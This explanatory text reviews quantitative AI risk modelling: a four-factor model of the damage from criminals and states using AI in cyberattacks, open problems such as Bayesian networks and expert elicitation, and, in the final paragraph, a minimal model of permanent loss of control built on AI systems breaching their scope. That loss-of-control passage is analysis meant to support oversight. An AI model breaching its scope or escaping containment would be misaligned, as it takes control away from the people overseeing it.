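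A failure rate says nothing about how much harm each failure does. To estimate that, researchers combine test results with expert judgments about what happens next. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for criminals and states that use AI in cyberattacks. Each model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

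Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors without AI. Experts then judged how each would change if AI systems reached a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark, and a computer simulation combined the experts' ranges. Modest changes in the factors compound, as do errors in estimating them. If AI raises each factor by 50%, expected damage is multiplied by 1.5^4, or about five.

Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of the nine models, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and more about harder benchmark tasks than easier ones. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates more cheaply, and one human expert checked their figures for how much AI would help attackers. The language models predicted less total risk than the human experts did and were more certain, which is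 worrying because the method is meant to reveal uncertainty.

Current AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but publishing them lets critics point to the estimate they reject. The models concern misuse by people, so a model of loss of control would have to replace the human attacker with an AI system whose aims and opportunities are much harder to count.

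*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. Risk assessment for nuclear plants assumes that engineers can name most of the ways a system may fail. That is harder for a general-purpose AI system, because it can be used almost anywhere, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors may not be visible in its output. In its code of practice, the European Union asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

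One proposal is to work through selected scenarios, as Murray and colleagues did. Another is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that could cause it. A network can represent safeguards that fail together, and researchers can update it after an incident, but it needs many more estimates than selected scenarios do. An event with ten possible yes-or-no causes has 1,024 (2^10) combinations of causes, and without simplifying assumptions experts would have to give a probability for each one. Jackson and colleagues also list unanswered questions about how to collect expert estimates, how to check a finished model, and who should maintain it as AI changes.

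Checking is especially difficult for permanent loss of control. A minimal model would be

annual risk = breaches of scope per year × share that people cannot quickly contain × share of those that become permanent

Suppose there are 100 serious breaches a year and people fail to quickly contain one in 100. If one in 10,000 of those uncontained incidents becomes permanent, the annual risk is 0.01% and the cumulative risk by 2100 is about 0.7%. If one in 100 does, the annual risk is 1% and the cumulative risk is about 52%. Better incident reporting could narrow estimates of the number of breaches and the share not quickly contained within a few years. There are no cases yet from which to estimate the share that become permanent, and that share could change considerably as AI systems become more capable.
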